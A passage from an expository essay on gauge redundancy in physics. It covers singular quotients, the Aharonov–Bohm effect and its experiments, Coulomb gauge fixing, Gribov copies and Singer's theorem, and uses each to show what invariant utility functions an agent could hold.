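Any two different states on the cone differ in a, b or c. These are continuous, so some continuous utility ranks one state above the other. Sjamaar and Lerman count a function on the quotient as smooth if it comes from a smooth invariant function on the original phase space. On the cone, these are the smooth functions of a, b and c, so their first derivatives with respect to q and p are zero at the tip.

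Suppose an agent wants the particle to be far from the origin. The utility |q| is continuous but has a kink at q = 0. The utility q² is smooth but flat at the tip, so moving a resting particle from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, while moving it from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21. The agent can use either utility to choose between options, but a planner that improves its plan by following the slope of a smooth utility would find no slope at the tip, even if the tip were the worst state.

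The rate at which the agent would trade q against p also depends on how we approach the tip. Suppose the agent wants the particle to be far away and slow, with utility 2q² − p². It would accept a small increase in p in return for an increase in q that is p/(2q) times as large. This exchange rate is 1/2 everywhere along the line p = q and 2 along p = 4q, but it is undefined at the tip itself. The same can happen wherever a utility is flat. On an ordinary plane the designer could avoid it by choosing a utility that slopes at the origin, but every smooth utility on the cone is flat at the tip.

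The set of orbits doesn't determine which utilities count as smooth, so we have to choose. Gotay and Bos consider flattening the cone into a plane with coordinates q² − p² and 2qp. Each state has its own point in this plane, and the tip looks like any other point. But q² + p², which is twice the energy of a unit mass on a suitable spring, is now the distance from the tip, so it has a kink there. The Poisson bracket of the two new coordinates is 4(q² + p²), so the bracket of two smooth functions need not be smooth. Gotay and Bos conclude that it is better to count all smooth functions of a, b and c as smooth.

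The quotient also forgets why the tip is special, since a point of the quotient doesn't record its stabiliser. (Groupoids can retain that information.)

### Rescaling the line

The cone still has many continuous utilities, but on some quotients the only continuous utilities are constants. For example, the set of states could be the real line, where multiplying x by any positive number changes only the description, as with an account balance in an unknown currency. The three orbits are the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers.

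Let U be a continuous invariant utility. Since x and x/n are in the same orbit, U(x) = U(x/n) for every positive whole number n. As n grows, x/n approaches 0, so by continuity U(x) = U(0) for every x, and U is constant.

The quotient has three points, but it isn't a Hausdorff space, where any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A neighbourhood of the zero orbit corresponds to an open set of numbers that contains 0 and is unchanged by rescaling. Such a set contains some small positive and negative numbers, and rescaling these gives all the nonzero numbers. So the only neighbourhood of the zero orbit is the whole space.

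An agent can still prefer credit to debt if its utility can jump, for example with −1 for debt, 0 for an empty account and 1 for credit. It would then value a credit of a millionth of a unit as much as one of a million units, and near zero the smallest error in measuring x could change the utility by a full point. Using only a ranking instead of numerical utilities doesn't help, because the agent is indifferent between x and x/n for every n, so if its ranking is continuous it is also indifferent between x and 0.

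The state at zero causes the trouble. If we exclude it, the quotient consists of two separate points, and the agent can rank them as it likes. The same thing happens with three particles on a line if both shifts and overall size are redundant, as Gryb proposes for size in cosmology. Only the ratio of the two gaps is then real, and many continuous functions of that ratio exist. But if the model includes the state in which all three particles coincide, every other arrangement can shrink towards it without leaving its orbit, so again only constant utilities are continuous.

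Bates and Lerman give an example in which the problem does not come from any single state. A point on the surface of a doughnut moves around the hole and around the tube at once, at speeds whose ratio is irrational, and all the states along its path count as the same. The path never closes and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the surface, so a continuous function that is constant along it is constant everywhere. A continuous utility that is equal on equivalent states therefore cannot distinguish any two of the infinitely many paths. In the corresponding phase space, even Hamilton's equations do not determine how a state moves through the quotient.

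None of this can happen with a compact group, such as the group of rotations. Its orbits are closed and bounded, so any two different orbits are some positive distance apart, and a continuous invariant utility can rank one above the other. Arms and colleagues add that if the group acts linearly on an ordinary vector space, a finite list of polynomials can tell all the orbits apart. On the cone, a, b and c form such a list.

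But the group doesn't have to be compact. The shifts of two particles form a non-compact group, which is why averaging over them failed, yet their quotient is a line. It is enough for the group to act properly. Suppose a sequence of states converges, and applying a transformation to each state gives another convergent sequence. If the action is proper, some subsequence of the transformations must converge too. Shifts pass this test because the two limits determine the limiting shift. Rescaling fails it. The states 1/n converge to 0, and multiplying each by n gives the constant sequence 1, but the factors n grow without limit. Bates and Lerman show that a proper action always has a Hausdorff quotient and enough smooth invariant functions to separate the orbits.

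### Why physicists often keep the redundant description

Given these results, physicists understandably often don't construct the quotient. Arms and colleagues observe that the earlier methods for singular cases didn't always apply, and sometimes gave conflicting results when they did. *Variations on Homological Reduction* instead uses the BRST method, which adds auxiliary variables to the original phase space and extracts the invariant quantities algebraically, though singularities limit this method too. Bradley and Weatherall note that there is no known recipe for removing redundancy from an arbitrary theory, and that a version without redundancy may not always exist.

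Gomes also argues in *Why Gauge?* that physicists need the redundant variables to couple subsystems. For example, two pairs of particles on a line each have one invariant separation, so quotienting each pair separately leaves two numbers. But the four particles together have three independent separations, because the distance between the pairs is also real. An agent whose model consists of the two separate quotients can't represent that distance, so it can't express a wish to bring the pairs together.

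### Symplectic reduction and surplus structure

Bradley and Weatherall argue that symplectic reduction has a different purpose from what philosophers call reduction, which is restating a theory in invariant quantities only. Philosophical reduction applies when a theory distinguishes two models that represent the same situation, as Newton's theory does with two universes that differ only in absolute velocity. It replaces the theory with one that has less structure. In symplectic reduction, the points of the constraint surface represent whole states, and moving along the orbits already preserves all of the surface's structure, so there is no surplus structure to remove.

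On their account, the reasons for symplectic reduction are practical. Different points look like different states, and physicists want an initial state to determine a unique future. On the constraint surface it doesn't, because the evolution depends on the arbitrary function v. Reduction can even add structure. Bradley and Weatherall judge how much structure something has partly by which transformations preserve it. Shifts along the orbits preserve the constraint surface, so by this standard it can have less structure than the quotient.

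They illustrate the difference by applying the same procedure to space itself. Every point of Newton's space is related to every other by a symmetry, so merging related points would leave only one. For two particles on a line at 0 and 3, merging the states that differ by a shift keeps the separation d = 3. Merging the points of the line that differ by a shift would put both particles in the same place, and a utility could no longer depend on d.

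The practical reason for passing to the quotient is weaker for an agent with a utility function than for a physicist who wants a unique future for every variable. If U is constant on orbits, v cancels from U's rate of change, so the agent can predict U just as well on the constraint surface as on the quotient. Passing to the quotient then does not change how the agent ranks plans.

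## The Aharonov–Bohm effect and the nonlocality of invariant quantities, from 1959

For two particles on a line, the separation alone distinguishes all the orbits. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted an electromagnetic effect that depends on more than the strengths of the electric and magnetic fields, which physicists once thought were enough to distinguish the orbits in electromagnetism. The effect depends on a further invariant, which belongs to closed loops rather than points. An agent that cares about such an invariant can't always evaluate the world one region at a time.

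We can describe a steady magnetic field by a vector potential A, which assigns an arrow to every point of space. The integral of A around a small loop is the magnetic flux (field strength times area) through the loop. In the general theory, A also includes the electric potential, and F stands for the electric and magnetic fields together. With steady magnets and no electric field, F is just the magnetic field.

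Replacing A with A + dλ, where dλ is the gradient of any smooth function λ of position, leaves F unchanged. The integral of dλ along a path is the difference between the values of λ at its two ends, which is zero for a closed loop. If the model also contains a quantum particle of charge q, its wavefunction ψ has to change too, to exp(iqλ/ħ)ψ, where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. This shifts the phase of ψ by an amount that can vary with position, but it doesn't change the probability of finding the particle at any given place.

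In the late nineteenth century, Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz rewrote Maxwell's equations without the potentials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists generally thought the two versions had the same content, which made A look like surplus structure.

### The phase around an enclosed flux

Aharonov and Bohm considered a beam of charged particles that splits in two and passes on either side of a long solenoid (a coil of wire carrying a current). The two halves recombine at a screen, where they interfere to produce bright and dark fringes. The magnetic field stays inside the solenoid and a barrier keeps the particles out, so F is zero along their paths. Gomes (2025), in *The Aharonov-Bohm effect*, notes that Ehrenberg and Siday proposed the same experiment in 1949 and Walter Franz described a similar one in 1939.

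Jacobs (2021), in *Symmetries as a Guide to the Structure of Physical Quantities*, calculates the effect one half of the beam at a time. The region to the left of the solenoid has no hole, and F is zero there, so the integral of A from the source to a point x is the same along every path in that region. Call this integral α(x). Then A = dα, and changing the description with λ = −α makes A zero, so the wave travels as it would without a magnet. Call that wave ψ_L. Undoing the change multiplies it by exp(iqα/ħ). The same reasoning applies on the right, so the total wave at a point on the screen is

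exp((iq/ħ)∫_left A) ψ_L + exp((iq/ħ)∫_right A) ψ_R.

The brightness depends only on the relative phase of the two terms. The solenoid changes this phase by q/ħ times the difference between the two integrals, which is the integral of A around the closed loop that the two paths form. That integral is the enclosed flux Φ, so

phase shift = qΦ/ħ.

*Comment on "Aharonov-Bohm Phase is Locally Generated Like All Other Quantum Phases"* (Gao, 2026) gives an explicit vector potential A for a solenoid with magnetic flux Φ. At distance r from the axis, A has size Φ/(2πr) and points around the solenoid. A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr, so the integral of A around it is Φ for any r.

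For an electron, whose charge has size e, a flux of h/2e, about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers, gives a phase shift of (e/ħ)(h/2e) = π. The fringes then move by half a period, so the bright ones become dark. In a solenoid with a radius of one micrometre, this flux requires a field of 0.66 millitesla, roughly ten times the Earth's. A flux of h/e gives a phase shift of 2π, and the fringes look the same as with no current.

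### Experiments

R. G. Chambers reported the first test in 1960. Instead of a solenoid, Chambers used a magnetised iron whisker about a micrometre thick, placed in the shadow of the thin charged fibre that split the electron beam. The whisker tapered, so the enclosed flux varied along its length and the fringes tilted. But a tapering magnet leaks some field, so a critic could still attribute the fringe shift to ordinary magnetic forces.

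Akira Tonomura and colleagues closed this loophole in 1986. They used a ring-shaped magnet a few micrometres across, which has no ends for the field to leak from. A layer of superconducting niobium trapped the field, and a layer of copper kept the electrons out. They compared electron waves that went through the hole in the ring with waves that passed outside it. The flux trapped by a superconductor is always a whole multiple of h/2e, so the phase shift should be either 0 or π, apart from full turns. Tonomura's group found only these two values.

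Gravity has an analogue of the electric version of the effect, in which the two halves of a wave spend time at different potentials. *Force-Free Gravitational Redshift* (2011) proposed a test in which atoms would be subject to a difference in gravitational potential but no classical force. *Massive quantum systems as interfaces of quantum mechanics and gravity* (2023) describes how Overstreet and colleagues detected the effect in 2022 with rubidium-87 atoms and a kilogram-scale mass. For an atom of mass m, a potential difference V that lasts for a time t produces a phase difference of mVt/ħ. If half of a rubidium atom's wave spent one second 10 centimetres from a 1-kilogram mass while the other half stayed far away, the phase difference would be about 0.9 radians. A force did act on the atoms in the 2022 experiment, but their deflection could not account for the whole phase shift.

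### What the field leaves out

A one-form is something we can integrate along a path, like A. It is closed if its integral is zero around every loop that we can shrink to a point within the region, and exact if it equals dλ for some function λ. Every exact one-form is closed, and in a region without holes every closed one-form is exact. The space around a solenoid has a hole, so a closed one-form there may not be exact. For example, let θ be the angle around the solenoid, and let C = (k/2π)dθ for some nonzero number k. Near any point, C is the gradient of kθ/2π, so it is closed. But θ grows by 2π on each trip around the solenoid, so C is not the gradient of any single-valued function on the whole region.

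Adding C to A therefore leaves F unchanged outside the solenoid but adds k to the integral around any loop that encircles the solenoid once. The holonomy, the total phase that a charge picks up around the loop, changes by qk/ħ. So F outside the solenoid does not determine the fringes.

For the weak and strong nuclear forces, F can fail to determine the potential up to a change of description, even when space has no hole. Carrying a particle around a loop can rotate its internal state about several axes, and the order of the rotations matters. Gomes gives an example of two potentials on an ordinary plane, one using rotations about a single axis and the other using rotations about two. Both have the same F, but no change of description turns one into the other.

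The potential A is redundant, because A and A + dλ describe the same situation. *Deflating the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (Wallace, 2014) proves that the integrals of A around loops remove exactly this redundancy. If A and A′ have the same integral around every loop, then the integral of A − A′ from a fixed point to x is the same along every path. It therefore defines a function λ(x) with dλ = A − A′, so A and A′ describe the same situation. Conversely, adding dλ to A does not change its integral around any closed loop. The loop integrals are therefore a maximal invariant for A, and the admissible utilities of A alone are exactly the functions of these integrals.

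The phase factor of a charge q depends on these integrals only up to whole multiples of h/q, which add full turns to the phase. If we also treat potentials that differ in this way as equivalent, the admissible utilities are functions of the holonomies. An agent whose model covers only electrons outside the solenoid then can't prefer a flux of h/e to no flux. If the agent cares about the current in the coil, its model has to include the coil.

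### A ring cut into two arcs

Suppose a thin ring surrounds the solenoid, and two points P and Q divide it into a left arc and a right arc. Let a be q/ħ times the integral of A from P to Q along the left arc, and let b be q/ħ times the integral from Q back to P along the right arc. Changing the description with λ adds q(λ(Q) − λ(P))/ħ to a and subtracts the same amount from b. We can choose λ to give this amount any value, so neither a nor b is invariant, but their sum is always qΦ/ħ.

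If the sum is π, for example, one description has a = 0 and b = π, and another has a = π/3 and b = 2π/3. We can always choose λ so that A is zero along any single arc. Each arc by itself is therefore in the same invariant state whether the current is on or off. Similarly, *Quantum mechanics, matter waves, and moving clocks* (2013) points out that an interferometer with only one path would measure no Aharonov–Bohm effect.

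A theory is separable if the states of the parts of a region determine the state of the whole. The invariants of A are nonseparable, because two arcs in the same states can form rings with different holonomies. When we centred three particles, a distant particle affected the utility, but we could have avoided this with a different rule. No rule avoids the problem here, because Wallace proves that every complete set of invariants of A alone is nonseparable.

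Gomes compares the effect to a paper cone. If we cut a 60-degree wedge out of a paper disc, join the edges, and carry an arrow around the tip without turning it, the arrow comes back rotated by 60 degrees, even though the paper is flat everywhere except at the tip. If we cut the cone into two pieces along lines from the tip, each piece lies flat on a table, so we can't detect the missing wedge from the curvature of either piece.

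### Whether local facts can determine the holonomy

The philosopher Richard Healey accepts nonseparability and treats holonomies as basic properties of whole loops. Jacobs objects that this leaves a pattern among the loops unexplained. Suppose two neighbouring loops share an edge and have phases of 0.4π and 0.6π. The larger loop around both then has a phase of π. This must be so if the phases come from integrals of A, because the two contributions from the shared edge cancel, but it requires an extra law if each loop's phase is a basic property. Healey answers that the small loops determine the large one by composing it. Jacobs replies that they are not parts of it in the usual sense, since the shared edge isn't in the large loop.

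Others treat the potential as real. In what Tim Maudlin calls the "One True Gauge" approach, one potential in each orbit is correct and gives every point its own state. This makes the theory separable, but no experiment could determine which potential is correct. Wakamatsu (2025), in *Unveiling the role of vector potential in the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, avoids stipulating one by isolating a gauge-invariant part of A that explains the whole phase shift. But Wallace's proof applies to that part too. Its value on one arc depends on facts outside the arc, as often happens with invariants that come from gauge fixing.

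Wallace instead considers A together with the charged matter. Let φ be the phase of ψ at each point. Neither φ nor A is invariant, but dφ − (q/ħ)A is, because λ changes both terms by the same amount. It is also local, since its value at a point depends only on φ and A nearby.

Suppose that a = 0 and b = π, and that a charged wave has the same phase everywhere on the ring. Integrating dφ − (q/ħ)A gives 0 for the left arc and −π for the right arc. If we redescribe the ring so that a = π/3 and b = 2π/3, φ rises by π/3 along the left arc and falls by π/3 along the right arc, so the two results are still 0 and −π. With the wave present, each arc has its own invariant, and together the two invariants determine the holonomy. On the paper cone, lines drawn outward from the tip play the same role as the wave. They let us measure the angle of each piece, and if the angles are 140 and 160 degrees, the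 whole cone has 300 degrees instead of 360.

This method fails only if the wave is exactly zero throughout one of the regions where the two pieces overlap. Wallace argues that we can ignore this case, because a quantum particle's wave can't stay exactly zero throughout a region. Quantum field theory also predicts that the flux slightly changes the vacuum around the solenoid even before a particle arrives, although Wallace knew of no experiment that had measured this.

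The main difficulty is extending the account. Wallace argues that the nuclear forces are separable too, but doesn't have an equally simple set of local invariants for them. Jacobs adds that if there are two kinds of charged matter, we can combine A with the phase of either one, and the choice is arbitrary.

Jacobs prefers sophistication. On this account, each point has its own set of possible values for the matter field, and A represents a connection, a structure that relates the values at neighbouring points. Descriptions that differ by λ are isomorphic. Jacobs considers the theory separable, because the connections on the two arcs determine the connection on the ring. The philosopher Neil Dewar objects that each arc's connection is isomorphic to one with no flux, so if isomorphic descriptions represent the same situation, the arcs don't determine the ring.

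Jacobs replies that this equivalence applies to descriptions of the whole universe, not of its parts. As with the two pairs of particles on a line, shifting one part alone can change its relation to the rest. The reply seems right, but it means an agent has to keep the redundant description of each part until it has joined the parts together.

Neither Jacobs nor Gomes thinks the phase shift occurs at a particular place. On Gomes's account, the charge's internal state travels along each path without turning, like the arrow on the cone, and the states from the two paths differ when the two halves of the wave meet. In *The Aharonov-Bohm phase is locally generated (like all other quantum phases)*, Marletto and Vedral (2019) make the stronger claim that entanglement between the charge and the photons of the electromagnetic field produces the phase locally, and that one could measure it without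 closing the loop.

The objection is that the phase along an open path changes with λ, as a and b do. Gao argues that Marletto and Vedral obtain an invariant phase only by using a formula for the field's energy that has the wrong sign and, even with the sign corrected, matches the standard interaction in only one gauge. *Probing quantum coherence at a distance and Aharonov-Bohm non-locality* (2020) points out that a second particle used in such a measurement also acquires a phase, and that only the integral around the full loop in spacetime is invariant.

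Aharonov and Bohm originally concluded that the potentials themselves have physical effects. In an interview in *Theoretical Discovery, Experiment, and Controversy in the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (2025), Aharonov instead describes the phenomenon as a nonlocal effect of the electromagnetic field. This view needs no new invariants, but it requires the field inside the solenoid to influence particles that never enter the solenoid. In *Nonlocality of the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*, Aharonov, Cohen and Rohrlich (2015) allow that local invariants may sometimes explain an aspect of the effect that develops gradually, but argue that they can't explain another that is instantaneous.

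### Utilities that do not add over regions

Suppose the centre of the screen is bright when the current is off, and an agent wants it to be bright. The agent's utility is 1 if the centre is bright and 0 if it is dark, so it is 1 with no flux and 0 with a flux of h/2e. This utility is invariant because it is a function of the holonomy. But it can't be the sum of an invariant utility for the left arc and one for the right arc, because each arc is in the same invariant state in both cases, so the sum would be the same too. The same is true if the ring is cut into more arcs.

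A utility proportional to the flux can be written as a sum over the two arcs if we allow terms that are not invariant, because a + b is proportional to the flux. But if the total is π, the left arc's share can be 0, π/3 or −100π, depending on the description. If the agent assigned each arc to a different subordinate and paid them according to a and b, either subordinate could raise their own pay by changing the description.

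We can also enlarge the model to include the inside of the solenoid. *Why Gauge?* cites Wayne Myrvold's result that, in a region with no holes and no charged matter, we can break down any invariant function into invariant functions of the region's parts. For example, the flux through the ring is the sum of the fluxes through small patches of the disc inside it. A utility proportional to the flux is then a sum of invariant contributions from the patches.

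The agent that wants a bright centre still can't add up its utility in this way. Suppose two thin solenoids pass through the ring, and each carries a flux of either zero or h/2e. The centre is bright if both are off, dark if exactly one is on, and bright if both are on, because the total phase is then 2π. Let a bright centre have utility 1 and a dark one 0. If the utility were a sum of one term for each solenoid, the two cases where the solenoids match would have the same total utility as the two where they differ, but the totals are 2 and 0. The states of the two solenoids together determine the utility, but neither solenoid contributes a fixed amount to it.

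Wallace's use of matter gives a similar result. The agent can calculate the holonomy from the invariants of the two arcs, but it must combine them before assigning a utility. If its model contains only A, it also needs to know how the descriptions of the two arcs match at P and Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory can be both gauge invariant and separable if it includes facts of this kind, which groupoids can record.

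## Choosing one description from each class, from Faddeev and Popov to Gribov and Singer

Physicists rarely calculate with holonomies, because there is one for every loop in space. They usually fix a gauge instead, by requiring the potential A to satisfy an equation. If the equation has exactly one solution in every orbit, its solutions form a section.

The Coulomb condition requires the divergence of A to be zero, so the arrows of A don't spread out from or converge on any point. Wallace (2024), in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing*, explains why this condition works in electromagnetism. Replacing A with A + dλ adds ∇²λ, the sum of the second derivatives of λ in the three directions of space, to the divergence. To satisfy the condition, we have to solve ∇²λ = −div A, which has exactly one solution for every A if λ must vanish far away.

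The Coulomb potential is also the smallest in its orbit, if we measure size by the integral of |A|² over space. Adding dλ to A adds the integral of |dλ|² plus twice the integral of A·dλ. Integration by parts turns the second term into −2 times the integral of λ div A, which is zero because div A = 0, so every other description is larger.

The phases a and b on the two equal-length arcs of the ring around the solenoid always add up to the same total. The Coulomb rule picks the smallest description, the one that minimizes a² + b², so it divides the total equally. If the total is π, both a and b are π/2.

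### What a gauge-fixed quantity depends on

Philosophers often object that a gauge-fixed description mixes real features with features that come from an arbitrary choice. Wallace replies that gauge-fixed quantities are invariant, as the gauge-fixed utilities of the two particles were. For instance, "the value of A at this point in Coulomb gauge" is the same whichever description of a situation we start from. The whole Coulomb potential is a maximal invariant, because two situations with the same Coulomb potential are the same situation.

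Wallace thinks the real problem is that most of these invariants are nonlocal. In Coulomb gauge, the magnetic field B determines A by the formula

A(x) = (1/4π) ∫ curl B(x′) / |x − x′| d³x′,

where the curl measures how the field circulates around a point. So the value of A at one point depends on the magnetic field everywhere. On the ring, a is half the total phase, which nobody could work out from the left arc alone. An agent that wants a to be small wants less current in a solenoid that the arc never touches.

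When there is charged matter, unitary gauge avoids this problem. We choose λ to make the wave ψ real and positive everywhere, so its phase is zero and A is proportional to the local invariant that Wallace used to explain the Aharonov–Bohm effect. The rule fails in a region where ψ is zero. It can also discard the overall phase of ψ, which may matter if the system is part of a larger world. Wallace adds that the rule may have no natural version for more complicated kinds of matter.

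Berghofer and François (2024), in *Dressing vs. Fixing*, argue that such invariants are "dressed" fields, not gauge-fixed potentials. If we solve the gauge condition for λ, the solution depends on A. Adding dα to A then subtracts α from λ, so A + dλ stays the same. They conclude that A + dλ is a new object rather than one of the descriptions in the orbit, and they agree with Wallace that it is usually nonlocal. Dressed fields correspond one to one with gauge-fixed potentials, so the dispute doesn't affect which utilities we can define.

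In physics the choice of gauge is mostly a matter of convenience, since every gauge leads to the same predictions. It matters much more for a utility that isn't invariant. For U = a on the ring, as for U = x1 in the two-particle world, one rule for choosing descriptions can reverse the preferences that another gives. *Why Gauge?* identifies one gauge that corresponds to a physically natural way of splitting the electric field, so the choice need not be arbitrary. But a gauge that is natural in this sense may be unrelated to what the agent's designer wanted.

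### What the Faddeev–Popov determinant corrects for

Quantum theory predicts measurements by averaging over all possible fields. If we average over potentials, we count each situation once for each of its infinitely many descriptions. Averaging over a section avoids this, but requires a correction for the size of each orbit, which the section doesn't include.

The lecture notes *Non-abelian gauge theory* explain the correction with rotations of a plane. The orbits are circles, and the positive half of the x-axis is a section. In polar coordinates, the area element dx dy becomes r dr dθ. Integrating a rotationally invariant function over θ gives a constant factor of 2π, which cancels from any average. The factor r remains because the length of each circle is proportional to its radius.

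Leaving out this factor would change the expected utility an agent calculates. Suppose x and y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent's utility is r² = x² + y². The expected utility is 2. If we average over the half-axis without the factor r, we get 1. An agent that made this mistake would choose a guaranteed utility of 1.5 over the gamble.

Popov and Faddeev worked out the general correction in *Perturbation Theory for Gauge-Invariant Fields*, a Kiev report of 1967 that appeared in English in 1972. We can find the factor from the gauge condition, which here is y = 0. Rotating the point (x, 0) by a small angle ε changes y by xε, so the factor is x. With many variables, the factor is a determinant. In electromagnetism the determinant is the same for every A, because λ changes the divergence by ∇²λ whatever A is. In the theories of the weak and strong forces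 it depends on A, so physicists have to include it in the calculation.

The condition y = 0 holds on the whole x-axis, which crosses each circle twice. If we integrate over the whole axis with the factor x, the two halves cancel. If we use |x| instead, we count every circle twice, which doesn't change an average. But a condition that held once on some orbits and three times on others would distort the average.

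### Gribov copies

Vladimir Gribov showed in 1978 that this kind of problem occurs in non-Abelian theories, such as those of the weak and strong forces, in which the order of two transformations can matter. Some orbits contain several potentials that satisfy the Coulomb condition, which physicists call Gribov copies. A small change of description λ changes the divergence of A by ∇²λ plus a term that contains A. These two terms can cancel only if A is large enough. When they do, potentials arbitrarily close to A on its orbit also satisfy the condition, exactly or nearly, and the Faddeev–Popov determinant is zero at A. Singer proved in *Some Remarks on the Gribov Ambiguity* (1978) that every direction from A = 0 eventually leads to such a point.

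Copies can also be far apart. Gribov found that the vacuum, usually described by A = 0, has another description that satisfies the condition and is far from zero. *Gribov Ambiguity Without Topological Charge* (1979) gives pairs of copies whose topological charge, a measure of how a field is twisted, is zero, so the problem isn't confined to twisted fields.

Gribov proposed keeping only the part of the Coulomb surface where the Faddeev-Popov operator has no negative eigenvalues. This part, the Gribov region, contains the local minima of the size of A along each orbit. Dell'Antonio and Zwanziger (1991) proved in *Every Gauge Orbit Passes Inside the Gribov Horizon* that every orbit has a smallest member, so the region contains at least one description of every situation. But some orbits have several local minima, so the region still contains copies.

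The next step is to keep only the smallest description in each orbit. Copies then remain only where two descriptions tie for smallest, which happens on the boundary of the remaining region, according to *On the Gribov problem in Yang-Mills theory* (2013). The rule is hard to use, and *Gribov Problem and Stochastic Quantization* reported in 2024 that nobody had yet constructed the quantum average with this restriction.

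We can see how the repairs work in a simple example. Let a description be a pair of numbers (h, y), where only h is real, and look for minima over y of the function

f = y⁴/4 − 2y² − hy.

The slope of f is zero when y³ − 4y = h. For h = 0 this gives y = −2, 0 and 2. The middle solution is a local maximum, so keeping only minima leaves −2 and 2. When h is slightly positive, the lowest minimum is near 2, and when h is slightly negative, it is near −2. If the agent's utility is U = y and we always choose the lowest minimum, the utility jumps by 4 as h passes through zero. The rule y = 0 would avoid the jump here, since it is a continuous section.

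### How much the copies matter in practice

In numerical work, physicists replace spacetime with a finite grid, or lattice. They can calculate invariant quantities on it without fixing a gauge, but they must fix one to calculate some other useful quantities. To do so, a computer searches for a local minimum in each orbit, and the result can depend on where the search starts.

Gao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Uncertainties from Gribov Copies in Lattice Calculation of Parton Distributions*, tested whether this matters in Coulomb gauge. They fixed the gauge of 100 field configurations eight times each, starting from random descriptions. In the five configurations they plotted, most of the searches ended at different copies. They then compared using the first copy found with using the smallest of the eight. The results for quarks in the vacuum and inside a pion agreed within statistical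 errors of less than 1 percent. A review from October 2026, *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles*, also concludes that the copies can have a measurable effect, but that it is negligible at the current precision.

In other gauges, the choice of copy matters more. Kudrov and Bornyakov (2025), in *Abelian and monopole dominance in SU(3) gluodynamics and Gribov copy effects*, studied a gauge that makes the field as similar as possible to several copies of electromagnetism. After discarding the rest of the field, they calculated the string tension, which is the energy per unit length needed to separate a quark from an antiquark. An effective search algorithm found copies that gave less than 90 percent of the correct value, while a less effective one could find copies that gave good agreement. Maas (2010), in *On gauge fixing*, notes more generally that different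 extra rules for choosing among the copies can give different values of gauge-dependent quantities.

If an agent's utility depended on such a quantity, the agent could value the same situation differently depending on which search algorithm it ran, or even on the random starting point.

### A rod with identical ends

Sometimes the redundancy itself rules out any continuous rule for choosing one description from each class. Suppose a uniform rod turns about its midpoint on a table. We label one end and let θ be the anticlockwise angle from east to that end. But the ends are identical, so θ and θ + π describe the same position. The agent's utility is U = cos θ, so it wants the labelled end to point east.

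We can make this utility invariant by always choosing the angle from 0 up to but not including π. The utility is 1 when the rod lies exactly east–west. If we turn the rod slightly clockwise from there, the chosen angle is just below π and the utility is close to −1, so the utility jumps by 2 at the east–west position.

Moving the seam changes what the agent wants. If we use angles from −π/2 to π/2, the utility is |cos θ|, and the agent wants the rod to lie east–west. If we use angles from π/2 to 3π/2, the utility is −|cos θ|, and it wants the rod to lie north–south. Both utilities have a kink at the seam, but neither jumps, because cos θ is zero there. With the seam at π/2, however, the utility sin θ would jump by 2.

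No rule can make both cos θ and sin θ continuous. These two numbers determine the angle, so such a rule would be a continuous section, and there isn't one. To prove this, suppose a continuous section exists and assigns the angle 0 to the east–west position. Now turn the rod slowly anticlockwise. At every moment the rule has two angles to choose from, which are π apart, and a continuous rule can't switch between them. The chosen angle therefore increases with the rod, and reaches π after half a turn. But the rod is then back in its original position, where the rule assigns the angle 0. (The same argument works if the starting angle is π.)

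Averaging U over the two descriptions gives (cos θ + cos(θ + π))/2 = 0, so the agent becomes indifferent to everything. The function cos 2θ is smooth and invariant, but it expresses a different value, since it is highest when the rod lies east–west and doesn't depend on which end points east. It ranks the positions in the same order as |cos θ| but ranks some gambles differently. An agent with utility cos 2θ is indifferent between having the rod at 45 degrees and an even chance of east–west or north–south, while an agent with utility |cos θ| prefers 45 degrees, which gives it a utility of about 0.71 compared with an expected 0.5 from the gamble. So someone who has decided that the agent should prefer east–west still has to choose how strongly.

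### Singer's theorem

Singer proved that, under certain assumptions, every gauge in a non-Abelian theory has the same problem, because no continuous rule chooses exactly one potential from each orbit. The proof assumes that the group is compact and non-Abelian, and that space is a three-dimensional sphere or spacetime a four-dimensional one. The paper gives the details for SU(N) with N of at least 2, which includes the groups of the weak and strong forces. Ordinary space counts as a sphere if the transformations all approach the identity far away, because we can then treat infinity as a single point.

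The proof compares the shape of the space of descriptions with the shape it would have if a section existed. For the rod, a section would let us specify any description by the rod's position and whether to swap the labels. The positions form a circle, so the descriptions would form two separate circles, one with the labels swapped and one without. In fact they form a single circle that covers the positions twice, like the edge of a Möbius strip. Mathematicians call such a bundle twisted, and they call a bundle that is just a product, like the two separate circles, trivial.

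In the simplest case of Singer's theorem, space is a three-dimensional sphere and the group is SU(2). A change of description assigns an element of SU(2) to every point of space. SU(2) is also shaped like a three-dimensional sphere, so each change of description wraps one sphere around the other a whole number of times. Continuous adjustments can't alter this number, so the changes of description fall into infinitely many separate pieces. If a section existed, the space of potentials would also have infinitely many pieces. But the straight line (1 − t)A + tA′ connects any two potentials A and A′, so the space of potentials has only one piece.

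In four dimensions with SU(3), the group of the strong force, the changes of description form a single connected piece but include loops that can't shrink to a point. Every loop of potentials can shrink, so a section is again impossible. Singer sets aside the potentials that have larger stabilisers than others, after showing that removing them leaves no holes that would invalidate the argument.

The theorem does not apply to electromagnetism, because its group is Abelian. It also does not apply if the condition at infinity is dropped, and Singer notes that continuous gauges are then easy to find. But choosing a different space may not help, since *Lattice computation of the Kugo-Ojima correlation function* (2023) reports that the problem also arises on a four-dimensional torus, in which each direction closes up on itself.

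Any rule for choosing one potential from each orbit therefore makes some continuous utilities discontinuous. Such a rule does not change utilities that are already invariant, such as one that depends only on the field's total energy. A corresponding theorem limits learned functions that first move each input to a standard representative.

### Using several local rules

Although no rule works everywhere, we can use different rules in different regions of the quotient. For the rod, rule 1 uses angles between −π/2 and π/2 and covers every position except north–south. Rule 2 uses angles between 0 and π and covers every position except east–west. Both are continuous where they apply. Between 0 and π/2, they choose the same angle. For the other positions that both cover, their angles differ by π, so we need a transition rule that adds or subtracts a half turn.

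This is enough to keep track of the descriptions, but it doesn't give U a single value. Under rule 1, the rod at 135 degrees is described as being at −45 degrees and has a utility of 0.71. Under rule 2, its utility is −0.71. At 45 degrees, the utility is 0.71 under both rules. So the agent is indifferent between the two positions under rule 1 and prefers 45 degrees under rule 2. The agent can use the transition rule to see why the numbers differ, but not to decide which to use.

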